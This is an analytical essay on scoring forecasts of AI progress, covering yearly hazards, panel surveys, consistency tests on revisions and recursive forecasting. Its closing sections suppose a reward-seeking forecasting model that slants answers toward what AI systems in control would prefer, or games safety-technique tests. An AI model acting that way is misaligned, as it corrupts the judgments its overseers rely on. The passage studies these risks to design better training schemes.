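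The two scores differ because the 2040 forecast doesn't specify the year in which the event happens. Given that it happens by 2040, the constant hazard assigns 2026 a probability of only 9.9%, which gives a log loss of 2.32 nats. Adding the 2040 forecast's loss of 0.51 nats gives 2.83.

The panel's nearer dates make the constant hazard unnecessary and give a similar result.

| Period | Cumulative probability at the end | Yearly hazard |
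|---|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | 10% | 5.1% |
| 2028–2030 | 20% | 3.9% |
| 2031–2040 | 60% | 6.7% |

With a hazard of 5.1% for 2026, the score is 2.97 nats. The table also shows that the hazard falls after 2027 and then rises, which is hard to see from the cumulative figures. Presumably few panelists believed that a solution would become less likely in 2028, and the dip may come from a preference for round numbers or from taking medians of separate answers.

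A score near 3 nats sounds terrible, but much of it is unavoidable when the date is uncertain. Someone who was sure that AI would help to solve a problem by 2040, and spread the probability evenly over the 15 years, would have scored 2.71. The scores become more useful when they compare people who answered the same question. Murphy and colleagues report the quartiles of the experts' answers, from which their scores can be estimated:

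| Position among the experts | By 2027 | Hazard for 2026 | Score for 2026 | By 2040 | Score for 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quartile | 3% | 1.5% | 4.19 | 30% | 1.20 |
| Median | 10% | 5.1% | 2.97 | 60% | 0.51 |
| Top quartile | 20% | 10.6% | 2.25 | 81% | 0.21 |

Scoring the yearly forecast favours the top quartile over the bottom one by a factor of 7.0, compared with 2.7 for the 2040 forecast. Splitting the forecast therefore gives more evidence about which experts anticipated the event, although the expert at a given quartile for 2027 may not be at the same quartile for 2040.

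Some of the panelists' reasons can also be graded. Many panelists with low forecasts argued that language models recombine known techniques and can't make the conceptual leaps that these problems require. One mathematician on the panel wrote that pattern matching "doesn't extend at all to deep creativity". One expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Panelists with high forecasts often relied on a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. These panelists were right about the pace, though the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from another company.

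Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from other studies for some members of the public. On the Millennium question, people with worse records tended to give higher probabilities, which made their forecasts slightly more accurate. The relationship was weak, with no correlation above 0.27 on any question.

### One proof, three possible dates

Under LEAP's rules, the event may not have happened yet. A "yes" requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

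The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann hypothesis the most classical and compelling of the seven challenges. Alpöge says he guided the search himself, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The specialists may well accept this as substantial assistance, but meeting the Clay Institute's requirements will take longer. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute holds that formal verification isn't enough for the prize, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it.

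The prize rules also require publication in a suitable outlet and a wait of at least two years. Alpöge's proof had no accompanying paper, so the institute can't award the prize before late 2028. The institute has awarded only one prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, and that took more than seven years, from 2002 to 2010.

Murphy and colleagues report that many of the panelists with low forecasts pointed to these rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also co-wrote the LEAP paper, explains that the two-year wait made a "yes" by 2027 almost impossible, so he gave it 2%. But he took Hassabis's statement seriously and gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median of either the experts or the superforecasters, and 80% for 2040.

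Whether Mayland or the median expert made the better forecast depends on which date counts:

| What counts as the event | Period | Median expert | Mayland | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The announcement of the proof | 2026–2027 | 10% | 2% | 5 in favour of the median expert |
| Recognition soon after the two-year wait | 2028–2030 | 10% | 38% | 3.8 in favour of Mayland |
| Recognition as slow as for Poincaré | 2031–2040 | 40% | 40% | 1 |

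None of this is visible in the 2040 forecast, where Mayland scores 0.22 and the median expert scores 0.51 in every row. Splitting the forecast shows that the two were partly answering different questions, since Mayland's 2% was a forecast about the prize rules. Many of the other low answers for 2027 and 2030 also came from people who had read the rules, so only part of the panel's 3 nats comes from underestimating AI.

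LEAP's wording could also be read more loosely, so that the Clay Institute's December statement already counts as a credible report that a solution exists. Yearly scoring needs a rule for the delay between a proof's announcement and its acceptance. An organiser could mark 2026 as pending, then date the event to the proof's announcement once mathematicians accept it. Forecasters would need to know this rule in advance, because Mayland would presumably have given a different number under it.

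Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* lists another result announced in 2026, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. If AI contributed enough to that solution, the event happened earlier in 2026, and the yearly scores stay the same.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium problem* (2024) is a stricter question that would still be open. It requires an AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave this a 26.5% chance of happening before 2030, with a median date of December 2035. Their probability was higher than the LEAP panel's 20% by the end of 2030, even though their question was harder.

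### One-year forecasts for 2025

The tournament's participants had to look about three years ahead. A survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked 421 people for forecasts of the end of 2025 only. Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
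| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some of them had less to predict than the starting scores suggest, because several weeks after the survey opened the organisers added results from OpenAI's o3 model, which had raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-Bench score to 71.7%. The RE-Bench result is approximate because it covers one company's model on five of the seven tasks.

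The largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI read the explanations of a few dozen respondents and found two likely causes. Respondents called the benchmark hard without extrapolating its trend, and they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous.

Forecasts of effects outside the benchmarks were worse. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was already out of date. But the more optimistic respondents expected revenue to triple, and even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem,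 and about 0.6% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The log scores total 2.15 nats, slightly worse than the 2.08 from forecasting 50% on every question, and more than half of the total comes from the weapons question. Respondents doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

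These respondents were not typical. AI Digest recruited them mostly through X and its own newsletter, and half of them expected AI to beat human workers at every task by 2030. The tournament's participants had forecast three times as far ahead, and their benchmark forecasts were much less accurate. The respondents' shorter horizon probably helped, but their belief in fast progress or the evidence everyone had seen since 2022 may also have helped. Data from the two surveys isn't enough to separate these explanations.

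In the AI Digest survey, people who expected such AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that some people with long timelines also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but doubt that the scores mean much. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades and differs from Eli Lifland mainly on this point.

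### The METR time horizon for 2026

In LEAP's eighth wave, participants forecast the longest time horizon any AI system would reach on METR's tasks by the end of 2026, measured at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

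On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The question is about the longest horizon reached, so the final answer can't be lower unless METR revises that estimate. The public's median forecast was therefore already too low, and the other two medians were less than half an hour above the result, with more than seven months to go.

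The experts' median implies growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, or doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run average for its 50% horizon. The four-month doubling time that forecasters now often use would have given 6.4 hours. If we start from the May result instead, even a seven-month doubling time gives 6.7 hours by the end of the year, about twice the experts' median.

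LEAP scores quantities with a proper scoring rule that depends on which value the panelist was asked for. For a median, the penalty grows at the same rate whether the forecast is too high or too low. For a 25th percentile, the value that the truth has a 25% chance of falling below, the penalty for being too high is three times the penalty for being too low by the same amount. If the horizon does end the year at 6.7 hours, an expert who said 3.4 will be penalised for a miss of 3.3 hours, and a superforecaster who said 3.5 for a miss of 3.2. Both groups will then have underestimated the pace of progress, and their scores on this question will be nearly the same.

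The panel's longer-range forecast may also prove too late. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from the May result, or less than ten months away at the slower rate.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a detailed story of how AI might develop. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview with one of its authors, summarises the dates. In the story, AI systems speed up progress in AI software by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026 and come close to automating coding in early 2027. About a year after coding is automated, they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

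Events in 2026 have been fairly close to the scenario. In November, the AI Futures Project calculated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. This figure may not measure quite the same thing as the scenario's, and it is for a later date and a single company, but the scenario clearly did not greatly overestimate the pace of progress in 2026. Its boldest claims concern 2027, so nobody can grade them yet.

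A scenario also can't receive a log score, because it describes one sequence of events without giving each event a probability. Lifland says that 2027 was Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the work began but that his median had moved later by publication. Most of the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years. If 2027 ends without superhuman AI, the scenario's date will be wrong, but someone who gave that year a probability of 25% could still have made a good forecast.

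Counting how many details came true is a poor substitute, since vague details come true more often. It also favors stories in which nothing unlikely happens. Lifland describes a world in which some extreme event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will write two years without one, yet the chance of at least one in 24 months is 52%. The story includes some unlikely events to try to correct for this, and each will probably count as an error if critics grade the story line by line.

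### Filling in missing years for the 2016 survey

Grace's team first surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and asked some questions about narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or playing Atari games. By 2023, people were scoring these forecasts with the Brier score, but some respondents had given a probability for 2026, ten years ahead, and their probabilities for 2023 were unknown.

One proposal was to assume a constant hazard. If P is the probability for ten years, the probability for seven is then 1 − (1 − P)^0.7. Another was to let the probability rise in a straight line from zero, which gives 0.7 × P. The two methods give similar answers for a forecast of 50% (38% and 35%) but not for one of 90% (80% and 63%).

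The choice between a constant hazard and a straight line can reverse the apparent direction of the error. Suppose researchers had given 90% to a group of tasks and AI systems had managed 70% of them by 2023. The researchers would look too optimistic with a constant hazard and too pessimistic with a straight line. The person who proposed the constant hazard admitted that it wasn't very realistic. For a technology that keeps improving, it probably puts too much probability in the early years.

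The proposal was meant to test whether question wording affected accuracy. Respondents asked for probabilities usually give later dates than those asked for years, but in a sample of ten of the narrow tasks, this held for only five. Three showed no difference, and in the other two, respondents asked for probabilities gave earlier dates. The ten years ended in 2026, so scorers can now grade the original answers without any assumption about the curve.

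### Why early results make forecasters look slow

A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve before 2040 only if it happens, so the early results from such questions always show events that came sooner than most forecasters expected. Suppose a panel answers 100 independent questions like this and correctly gives each a hazard of 5% for the first year. After a year, about five of the events have happened. Anyone who looks only at those five will see that the panel gave 5% to events that all happened, and will conclude that it badly underestimated progress. The other 95 questions each score 0.05 nats for a year without the event. The average score over all 100 is 0.20 nats, which is what a well-calibrated panel should expect.

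The forecast about the Riemann hypothesis is open to this bias because it attracts attention for resolving 14 years early. The Olympiad result and the METR horizon are open to it too, since a record can pass a forecast at any time before the deadline, but a shortfall can only be confirmed once the deadline comes. The tournament's benchmark questions and the AI Digest survey had fixed dates, so they are better evidence that forecasters underestimated AI. Organisers can remove the bias from the other questions by scoring all of them every year, including the ones where nothing happened.

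The results also overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both the tournament and LEAP, and some superforecasters may well have taken part in both. The AI Futures Project collaborated on the review of the AI Digest survey, whose questions follow the view of AI progress in *AI 2027*. More importantly, the Olympiad medal, the FrontierMath scores and the Riemann proof all depend on how quickly AI has improved at mathematics. Someone who underestimated that improvement in 2022 would have been wrong about all three, so a tally of errors would include the same mistake three times.

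## Can this year's forecast be scored against next year's?

A panelist who states the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 every January from 2027 will give ten answers before the deadline, each drawing on one more year of evidence than the last. Comparing each answer with the next might therefore show, long before 2036, how good a forecaster the panelist is. It would also test their views about the later years, which a score for this year's hazard leaves out.

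### Why today's probability is an average of next year's

B gives AGI a hazard of 2% a year. With ten years to go, B's probability that AGI arrives in time is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. A year later, B will hold one of two probabilities. If AGI has arrived, it will be 100%. If not, nine years remain and it will be 1 − 0.98⁹, or 16.6%. Weighting these by B's own chances for the year gives

0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 16.6% = 18.3%

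which is B's probability today. The same holds for every consistent forecaster and every kind of news: today's probability equals the expected value of next year's. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

A forecaster who breaks the rule can lose money to a trader who has no opinion about AI. Suppose a bet pays one dollar if AGI arrives, and the forecaster will sell it for 18 cents today and buy it back next year for an average of 25 cents. A trader who knows this can expect to make seven cents on each bet. The forecaster already expects the coming evidence to make AGI look more likely, and should have raised the price to 25 cents today.

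The rule fixes the average of next year's possible probabilities, which may be far from the most likely one. B expects a fall of 1.7 percentage points with 98% probability and a rise of 81.7 points with 2% probability. Weighted by probability, these balance, but the forecast will usually fall slightly. If AGI does not arrive within the ten years, which B thinks 82% likely, B's yearly answers will be 18.3%, 16.6%, 14.9%, 13.2% and so on, down to 2.0% and then zero. Someone who saw only that series might accuse B of being slow to admit a mistake. But if B had anticipated the decline by starting at 5%, B would have understated the probability of AGI.

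Drift also occurs on questions where the passing of time is not evidence. A forecaster who is 80% confident that a company will release a certain model expects most news to support that forecast. They might see an 80% chance that their forecast will be 84% next month and a 20% chance that it will be 64%, which averages to 80%. So confident forecasts usually become more confident, with an occasional large drop in confidence.

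Testing whether forecasters update too slowly requires many questions, including those where the rare jump happened. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested whether a rise on one day predicted another rise on the next, using about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on the platform. On most questions it predicted a slight fall, probably because a few stray forecasts can move the overall forecast for a day when a question has few followers. On the most popular questions, the correlation between one day's change and the next was perhaps 0.1, and it disappeared over two days. These results suggest that Metaculus is not slow to update from day to day, but a daily test could easily miss forecasters who take many months to absorb a change in AI progress.

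AGI hasn't arrived, so no forecast of it has jumped to 100%. In every existing series of forecasts, the probability of AGI by a fixed date should therefore have drifted down. When that probability rises, or stays level for several years, the forecaster has seen evidence of faster progress than they expected.

### Why a median can move later every year

At the start of 2027, B's median date for AGI is 2061. If the year passes without AGI and B learns nothing else, the median becomes 2062, then 2063 a year later. The median stays 34 years away, which a critic might object to, because B's forecast uses a constant hazard of 2% a year.

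A year without AGI can push the median date back by more than a year. With Davidson's hazard of 1/(N + m) after N failed years, the median wait is N + m − 1 years. With m at 300, that is 369 years from the end of 2026 and 370 years from the end of 2027, so one year without AGI moves the median date from 2395 to 2397, because each failure also makes AGI look harder. For a forecaster whose hazard rises steeply over the next few years, a year without AGI moves the median by much less than a year.

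The expected-value rule doesn't apply to medians. After one year, B's median has a 2% chance of being 2027 and a 98% chance of being 2062, for an average of 2061.3, so B can predict that the median will move later on average and still be consistent. The rule does apply to the mean arrival date, but few forecasters publish the mean, because a small chance of arrival in the distant future dominates it and it doesn't exist for anyone who thinks AGI may never come.

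Medians also exaggerate some changes of mind. Suppose a forecaster gives a 52% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and thinks that if it hasn't come by then, some deep obstacle will delay it until after 2050. The median is 2030 or slightly earlier. If a little bad news then lowers the 52% to 49%, the median moves past 2050, so a change of three percentage points shifts it by at least two decades.

### A test for changing one's mind too much

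The rule leads to a test that works without knowing whether a forecast was right. Write p for today's probability and p′ for next year's. Since the expected value of p′ is p, the expected squared revision is

E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p²

Summing this over the years until the answer is known cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the expected square of the final probability minus p². The final probability is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and its expected value is p. The expected total of the squared revisions is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p).

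Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this identity into a statistical test. They call the sum of squared revisions movement and p(1 − p) uncertainty. In one of their examples, a person watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance that both are heads, starting at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to zero, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75. The identity also holds over part of a series, where expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. People who keep changing their minds without becoming more certain therefore show excess movement.

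For B's ten-year question, the expected movement is 0.149. If AGI doesn't arrive within the ten years, the movement from the ten small falls totals 0.003, and if it does, the total is between 0.67 and 0.96, depending on the year. B's most likely record therefore shows about a fortieth of the average movement, even though B's forecasts are sound. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no test can show that a single forecaster moves too little, because a belief can always approach certainty in tiny steps, as B's does.

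A single forecaster can be shown to have moved too much, but only if the forecasts swing wildly. From a start of 18.3%, their general formula gives a consistent forecaster at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.1. Reaching that in ten yearly revisions would take an average change of about 46 percentage points each time. For pooled data, they recommend an ordinary test of averages, but only when total movement is at least 3. It would take about twenty independent questions like B's to expect that much movement, and the arrival of AGI provides only one.

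When researchers applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others, which suggests a lasting habit. Rounding and careless typing could not plausibly explain a gap that large. Prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, passed the test once the researchers had removed very brief fluctuations.

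A forecast can move too much because the forecaster overreacts to news or forgets older evidence, and too little because the forecaster underreacts or clings to a first impression. The same person can make both errors. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*). A timeline forecaster who did this would revise too much after each minor model release and too little after a real break in the trend, and the two errors could cancel out in the total movement.

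The test measures consistency, so someone who misunderstands how AI works will pass if they update correctly within that misunderstanding. It also cannot detect errors in a single revision from 50%, because the movement always equals the reduction in uncertainty, whatever the revision's size or direction. An organiser who tracks the probability of AGI by a forecaster's median date, which starts at 50% by definition, will therefore learn nothing from testing the first revision.

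### Eight years of revisions at the AI Futures Project

Few people have published as many dated revisions as Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Their median dates for AGI below come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, except the last row, which is based on the shift of about a year and a half in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
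|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's probabilities changed less dramatically between 2018 and November 2020 than his median, which moved forty years earlier. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, from which the project roughly inferred the 2070 median. By early 2020 the 30% had become 40%. In November 2020 he thought there was about a 50% chance that a "point of no return" would come by 2030, which is a different event but suggests a still higher figure for 2040. Even if that figure was 80%, his squared revisions add up to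 0.17, which is below the expected total of 0.21 for a forecast that starts at 30%.

Lifland's change in July 2022 shows the same thing on a smaller scale. His median date became ten years earlier, and his probability for 2036 rose from a little over 10% to about 20%, which is a squared revision of roughly 0.01. He explained that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks.

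Both medians moved later during 2025. Kokotajlo's went from 2027 to the end of 2030, a larger shift than the passing of a year can explain. His reason in February was an argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. Lifland's reasons in July were corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. Several newspapers made the change look larger by comparing the date in the *AI 2027* scenario with medians from the group's new model. The authors' own medians were already 2028 and 2031 when they published the scenario.

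The forecasts then began moving earlier instead of later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, the AI that could replace a leading company's programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, their medians were November 2027 and January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

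The zigzag is weak evidence that the group overreacts, judging by the excess-movement test. Lifland's December 2025 forecast gives about a 33% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, assuming a constant hazard between his published dates. By August, his probability had risen to 50%. The squared revision is 0.03, compared with an expected total of 0.22 by the time the question resolves. If the November evidence took his probability to 85%, that would add 0.12 to the total squared movement, but it would also reduce uncertainty by 0.12, because he started from 50%.

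Part of the August change may reflect a change in the question rather than a revised view. From that month, the forecasts left out the chance of a deliberate slowdown, which makes an early arrival more likely without any news about AI. The rule compares two answers to the same question, so it needs a forecast that keeps its definition and conditions. Full probability distributions would also help, and a reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked for a record of how the authors' distributions had changed.

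Agreement among the authors adds little evidence. They share a model and much of their data, and both of the April revisions followed from the same METR measurements. They also influence one another. Lifland and a colleague made the argument that persuaded Kokotajlo in February 2025, and in August 2026 Kokotajlo adopted a slower growth rate for coding uplift partly out of deference to Lifland. If each pair of n forecasters' revisions has correlation r, their average carries as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent revisions. For three people with a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.15, so a simultaneous move to earlier dates by all three is close to a single observation.

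### LEAP asks the same question twice

In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, LEAP asked its hundreds of panelists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. On this scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists assigned a probability to each level. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question about nine months later, in April and May 2026.

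Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of these experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The public's mean level rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

These numbers are expected values for a fixed date, so the rule applies to them. If the panelists were consistent and their first answers were sound, the average change expected in advance should have been zero. A rise of 0.2 could mean that they had underestimated AI in 2025, or that those nine months brought more progress than a sound forecaster would have expected. One repetition isn't enough to tell which, because all 264 panelists were reacting to the same nine months of news. If their revisions correlate at only 0.1, the panel's average revision is about as informative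 as the average from ten independent forecasters.

Individual changes varied much more than the averages suggest. About 15% of participants (roughly 40 people) raised their expected level by more than one point, 11% (roughly 29) lowered it by more than one point, and 74% stayed within a point of their first answer. If each large change were independently as likely to be a rise as a fall, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, and more often if participants were reacting to the same news.

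Augenblick and Rabin's identity also holds for expected values if the variance of the forecaster's distribution replaces p(1 − p). Suppose a panelist's distribution has a standard deviation of about one and a half levels, or a variance of 2.25, and the panelist will learn the answer at an even rate until the end of 2040. The average squared revision over nine months should then be about 0.11. The actual average was at least 0.26, since 26% of participants moved by more than a full level. People moved a long way in both directions, which suggests that many of them didn't reproduce their earlier reasoning when they answered a long question again, although uneven learning and the amount of AI news in the period may explain part of the excess. The institute could measure this noise by repeating a question after one week, when almost no change would be due to new information.

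This calculation requires the variance. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without some information about scale, any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a consistent forecaster. For example, if a forecaster's expected date for AGI swings between 2040 and 2060, that is suspicious if they are sure AGI will come this century, but it may be reasonable if they allow a small chance of a date thousands of years away.

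### Turning the comparison into a score

If forecasters are paid according to the consistency of their series, and not just checked for it, the choice of penalty affects whether they should report honestly. Suppose organisers penalise B by the squared distance between this year's probability and next year's. B expects a penalty of 0.0136 for reporting an honest 18.3%, and 0.0139 for reporting 16.6%, which is B's most likely probability next year. The honest report does slightly better because the expected squared penalty is lowest at the expected value of next year's probability, which is today's probability. Penalising the plain distance would instead reward B for reporting 16.6%, with an expected penalty of 0.017 compared with 0.033 for the honest report.

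This kind of score can reflect developments that don't affect a score for the year's hazard. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, B's log score for the year is 0.02 whatever else happened. But suppose progress in 2027 is so rapid that in January 2028 a sound forecaster gives 30% for AGI by the end of 2036. Someone who said 28% a year earlier gets a penalty of 0.0004, while B's long-range forecast gets 0.0137.

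If the forecaster reports honestly, the expected total of the yearly penalties is the p(1 − p) derived above, which is the Brier score the forecaster expects on the original question. The chain splits that single distant score into yearly parts, as hazards split the log score.

Scoring this year's forecast against next year's rewards people for hiding changes of mind if the same person gives both. Suppose someone said 18.3% last year, now believes 30%, and expects to say 30% next year. If they are penalised for the gap between each year's forecast and the next, they minimise the total penalty by saying about 24% this year, roughly halfway between the two numbers. Organisers can avoid this by comparing each forecast with a later one from someone else, who has no stake in the earlier forecast.

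### Recursive forecasting

AI models offer another way to avoid the loophole, because a model may optimise only for the reward for its current answer. Arun's proposal *Recursive forecasting*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, starts from such a model. In his fictional example, developers have trained the model on forecasts that resolve within a month, so it predicts a month ahead very well. For questions that take longer to resolve, they could reward it only for answers that looked good immediately. When asked in August about a November election, it produces polished reasoning and a poor forecast, even though it could have done better.

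Arun's remedy replaces the three-month forecast with three one-month forecasts:

1. On 7 August, the model predicts what it will predict on 7 September about its 7 October forecast of the election.
2. On 7 September, it predicts its 7 October forecast. The developers compare this with the August answer and reward or penalise the August answer accordingly.
3. On 7 October, it forecasts the winner. The developers use this to score the September answer.
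4. On 7 November, the result is known, and the developers use it to score the October answer.

The argument for honesty works backwards from the election. The result decides the model's reward for its October answer, so it does best by giving its true probability then. In September it expects an honest October answer, so its best prediction is its own current probability of the result. The same reasoning applies to August. If the model can foresee a mistake in a later answer, it should also expect the later model to have a reason to avoid that mistake. Arun suggests explaining this to the model, but the model has to believe that the developers will follow through.

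For AGI by 2036, the chain would have one link per year. Each link would also include some fact, namely whether AGI has arrived. If it arrives in 2030, for example, the next value is 100% and the chain ends.

The scheme closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard method for training AI systems to predict long-run results. The method keeps an estimate V(s) of how good each situation s is. After moving from s to a new situation s′ and receiving an immediate reward r, it updates the estimate:

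V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ discounts later rewards. A forecasting chain has no immediate reward and no discounting, so r is 0 and γ is 1. With α at 0.1, a fall from 18.3% to 16.6% would lower the estimate for the original situation to 18.1%, and an arrival would raise it to 26.5%. If the true hazard is 2%, these changes cancel on average, so the expected estimate stays at 18.3%.

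Temporal difference learning improves its estimates by passing through similar situations many times, but nobody can replay the years before AGI. Arun instead assumes that the model can already forecast well and wants to give it an incentive to do so. The scheme might therefore work even without further training.

### Chained markets

A trader who thinks a long-range market is wrong may still refuse to tie up money in it for years. *Iterative Prediction Markets* gives the example of a market on whether anyone will discover faster-than-light travel before 2030. With more than six years to go, buying "no" at 90 cents on the dollar would earn only about 1.5% a year. It proposes opening a new market every year, or every month, and settling each one according to the opinion in the next, except for the last, which would depend on whether the discovery had happened.

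The prices depend heavily on how the markets are settled. One version settles each market as "yes" if the next market's price is above 50%. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that if the final question is whether a die will land on six, the chance is one in six, so the last market's price never exceeds 50% and every earlier price should be 0%. For B's ten-year AGI question, the next market's price would be above 50% only if AGI arrived during the year. Each price would then be about 2%, and none would reflect the ten-year probability of 18.3%.

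Settling each market at the next market's price keeps the probability, but it brings the long-range price's distortion back into the yearly prices. If traders demand interest for waiting, they may expect "no" to cost 90 cents this year, 91 next year and so on until 2030. The commenter suggested paying in money that can be spent only in 2030, so that traders would have no reason to demand interest.

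Chained markets are also least reliable when there are few traders, which is when people most need them. An ordinary long-range market with plenty of traders already works like a chain, because someone who expects the price to rise can buy now and sell after it does. With few traders, next year's price may reflect a handful of chance trades, so nobody can count on it to reward a good forecast. It is also easy to manipulate. A trader who holds 1,000 contracts that each pay next year's price in dollars gains $100 for every ten cents that price rises, and may be able to push it up ten cents for less than $100.

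### When a chain fails

The last forecast in the chain has to be scored against a fact that people can trust. Without one, as Arun notes, a model could predict anything as long as later predictions agreed. A forecaster who says 50% every year, and expects every successor to say 50%, would be penalized only at the deadline, which for AGI by 2050 is decades away. Until then, high agreement between successive forecasts may mean that they are excellent or that nobody is thinking about them.

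For some AI questions, the deadline may not help either. Suppose developers ask a model whether AI systems will take control from humans. If AI systems do take control, they may also control how forecasts are rewarded, so a model that seeks reward has an incentive to give the answer those systems would prefer. Arun recommends using chains mainly for events that will resolve well before any takeover, or for early warnings such as the first failures of measures to control AI systems. The measurement could also be corrupted while humans are still in charge. If developers judge a safety technique by how well it performs on test models, a forecasting model gains by recommending whatever will do well on those tests, even if it fails on real systems.

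Biases can build up from link to link. A model that is just bad at forecasting elections makes its error once, in the final forecast, and the earlier links pass it back unchanged. But a model biased toward optimistic answers may add a little optimism at every link. Arun finds that the bias grows linearly with the number of links under a Brier score and exponentially under a log score. Adding two percentage points per link would turn B's 18.3% into 38.3% over ten links. If each link instead multiplied a small probability by 1.1, ten links would turn 2% into about 5%.

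Arun expects training to correct this, since developers can penalise the error that each biased step produces. For rare events the correction may be very slow. A two-point bias adds 0.0004 to B's yearly penalty, which averages 0.0136 even without bias. The typical revision is about 12 points, including the rare jump to 100%, so detecting a steady two-point error would take well over a hundred independent links, and one question about AGI provides only ten.

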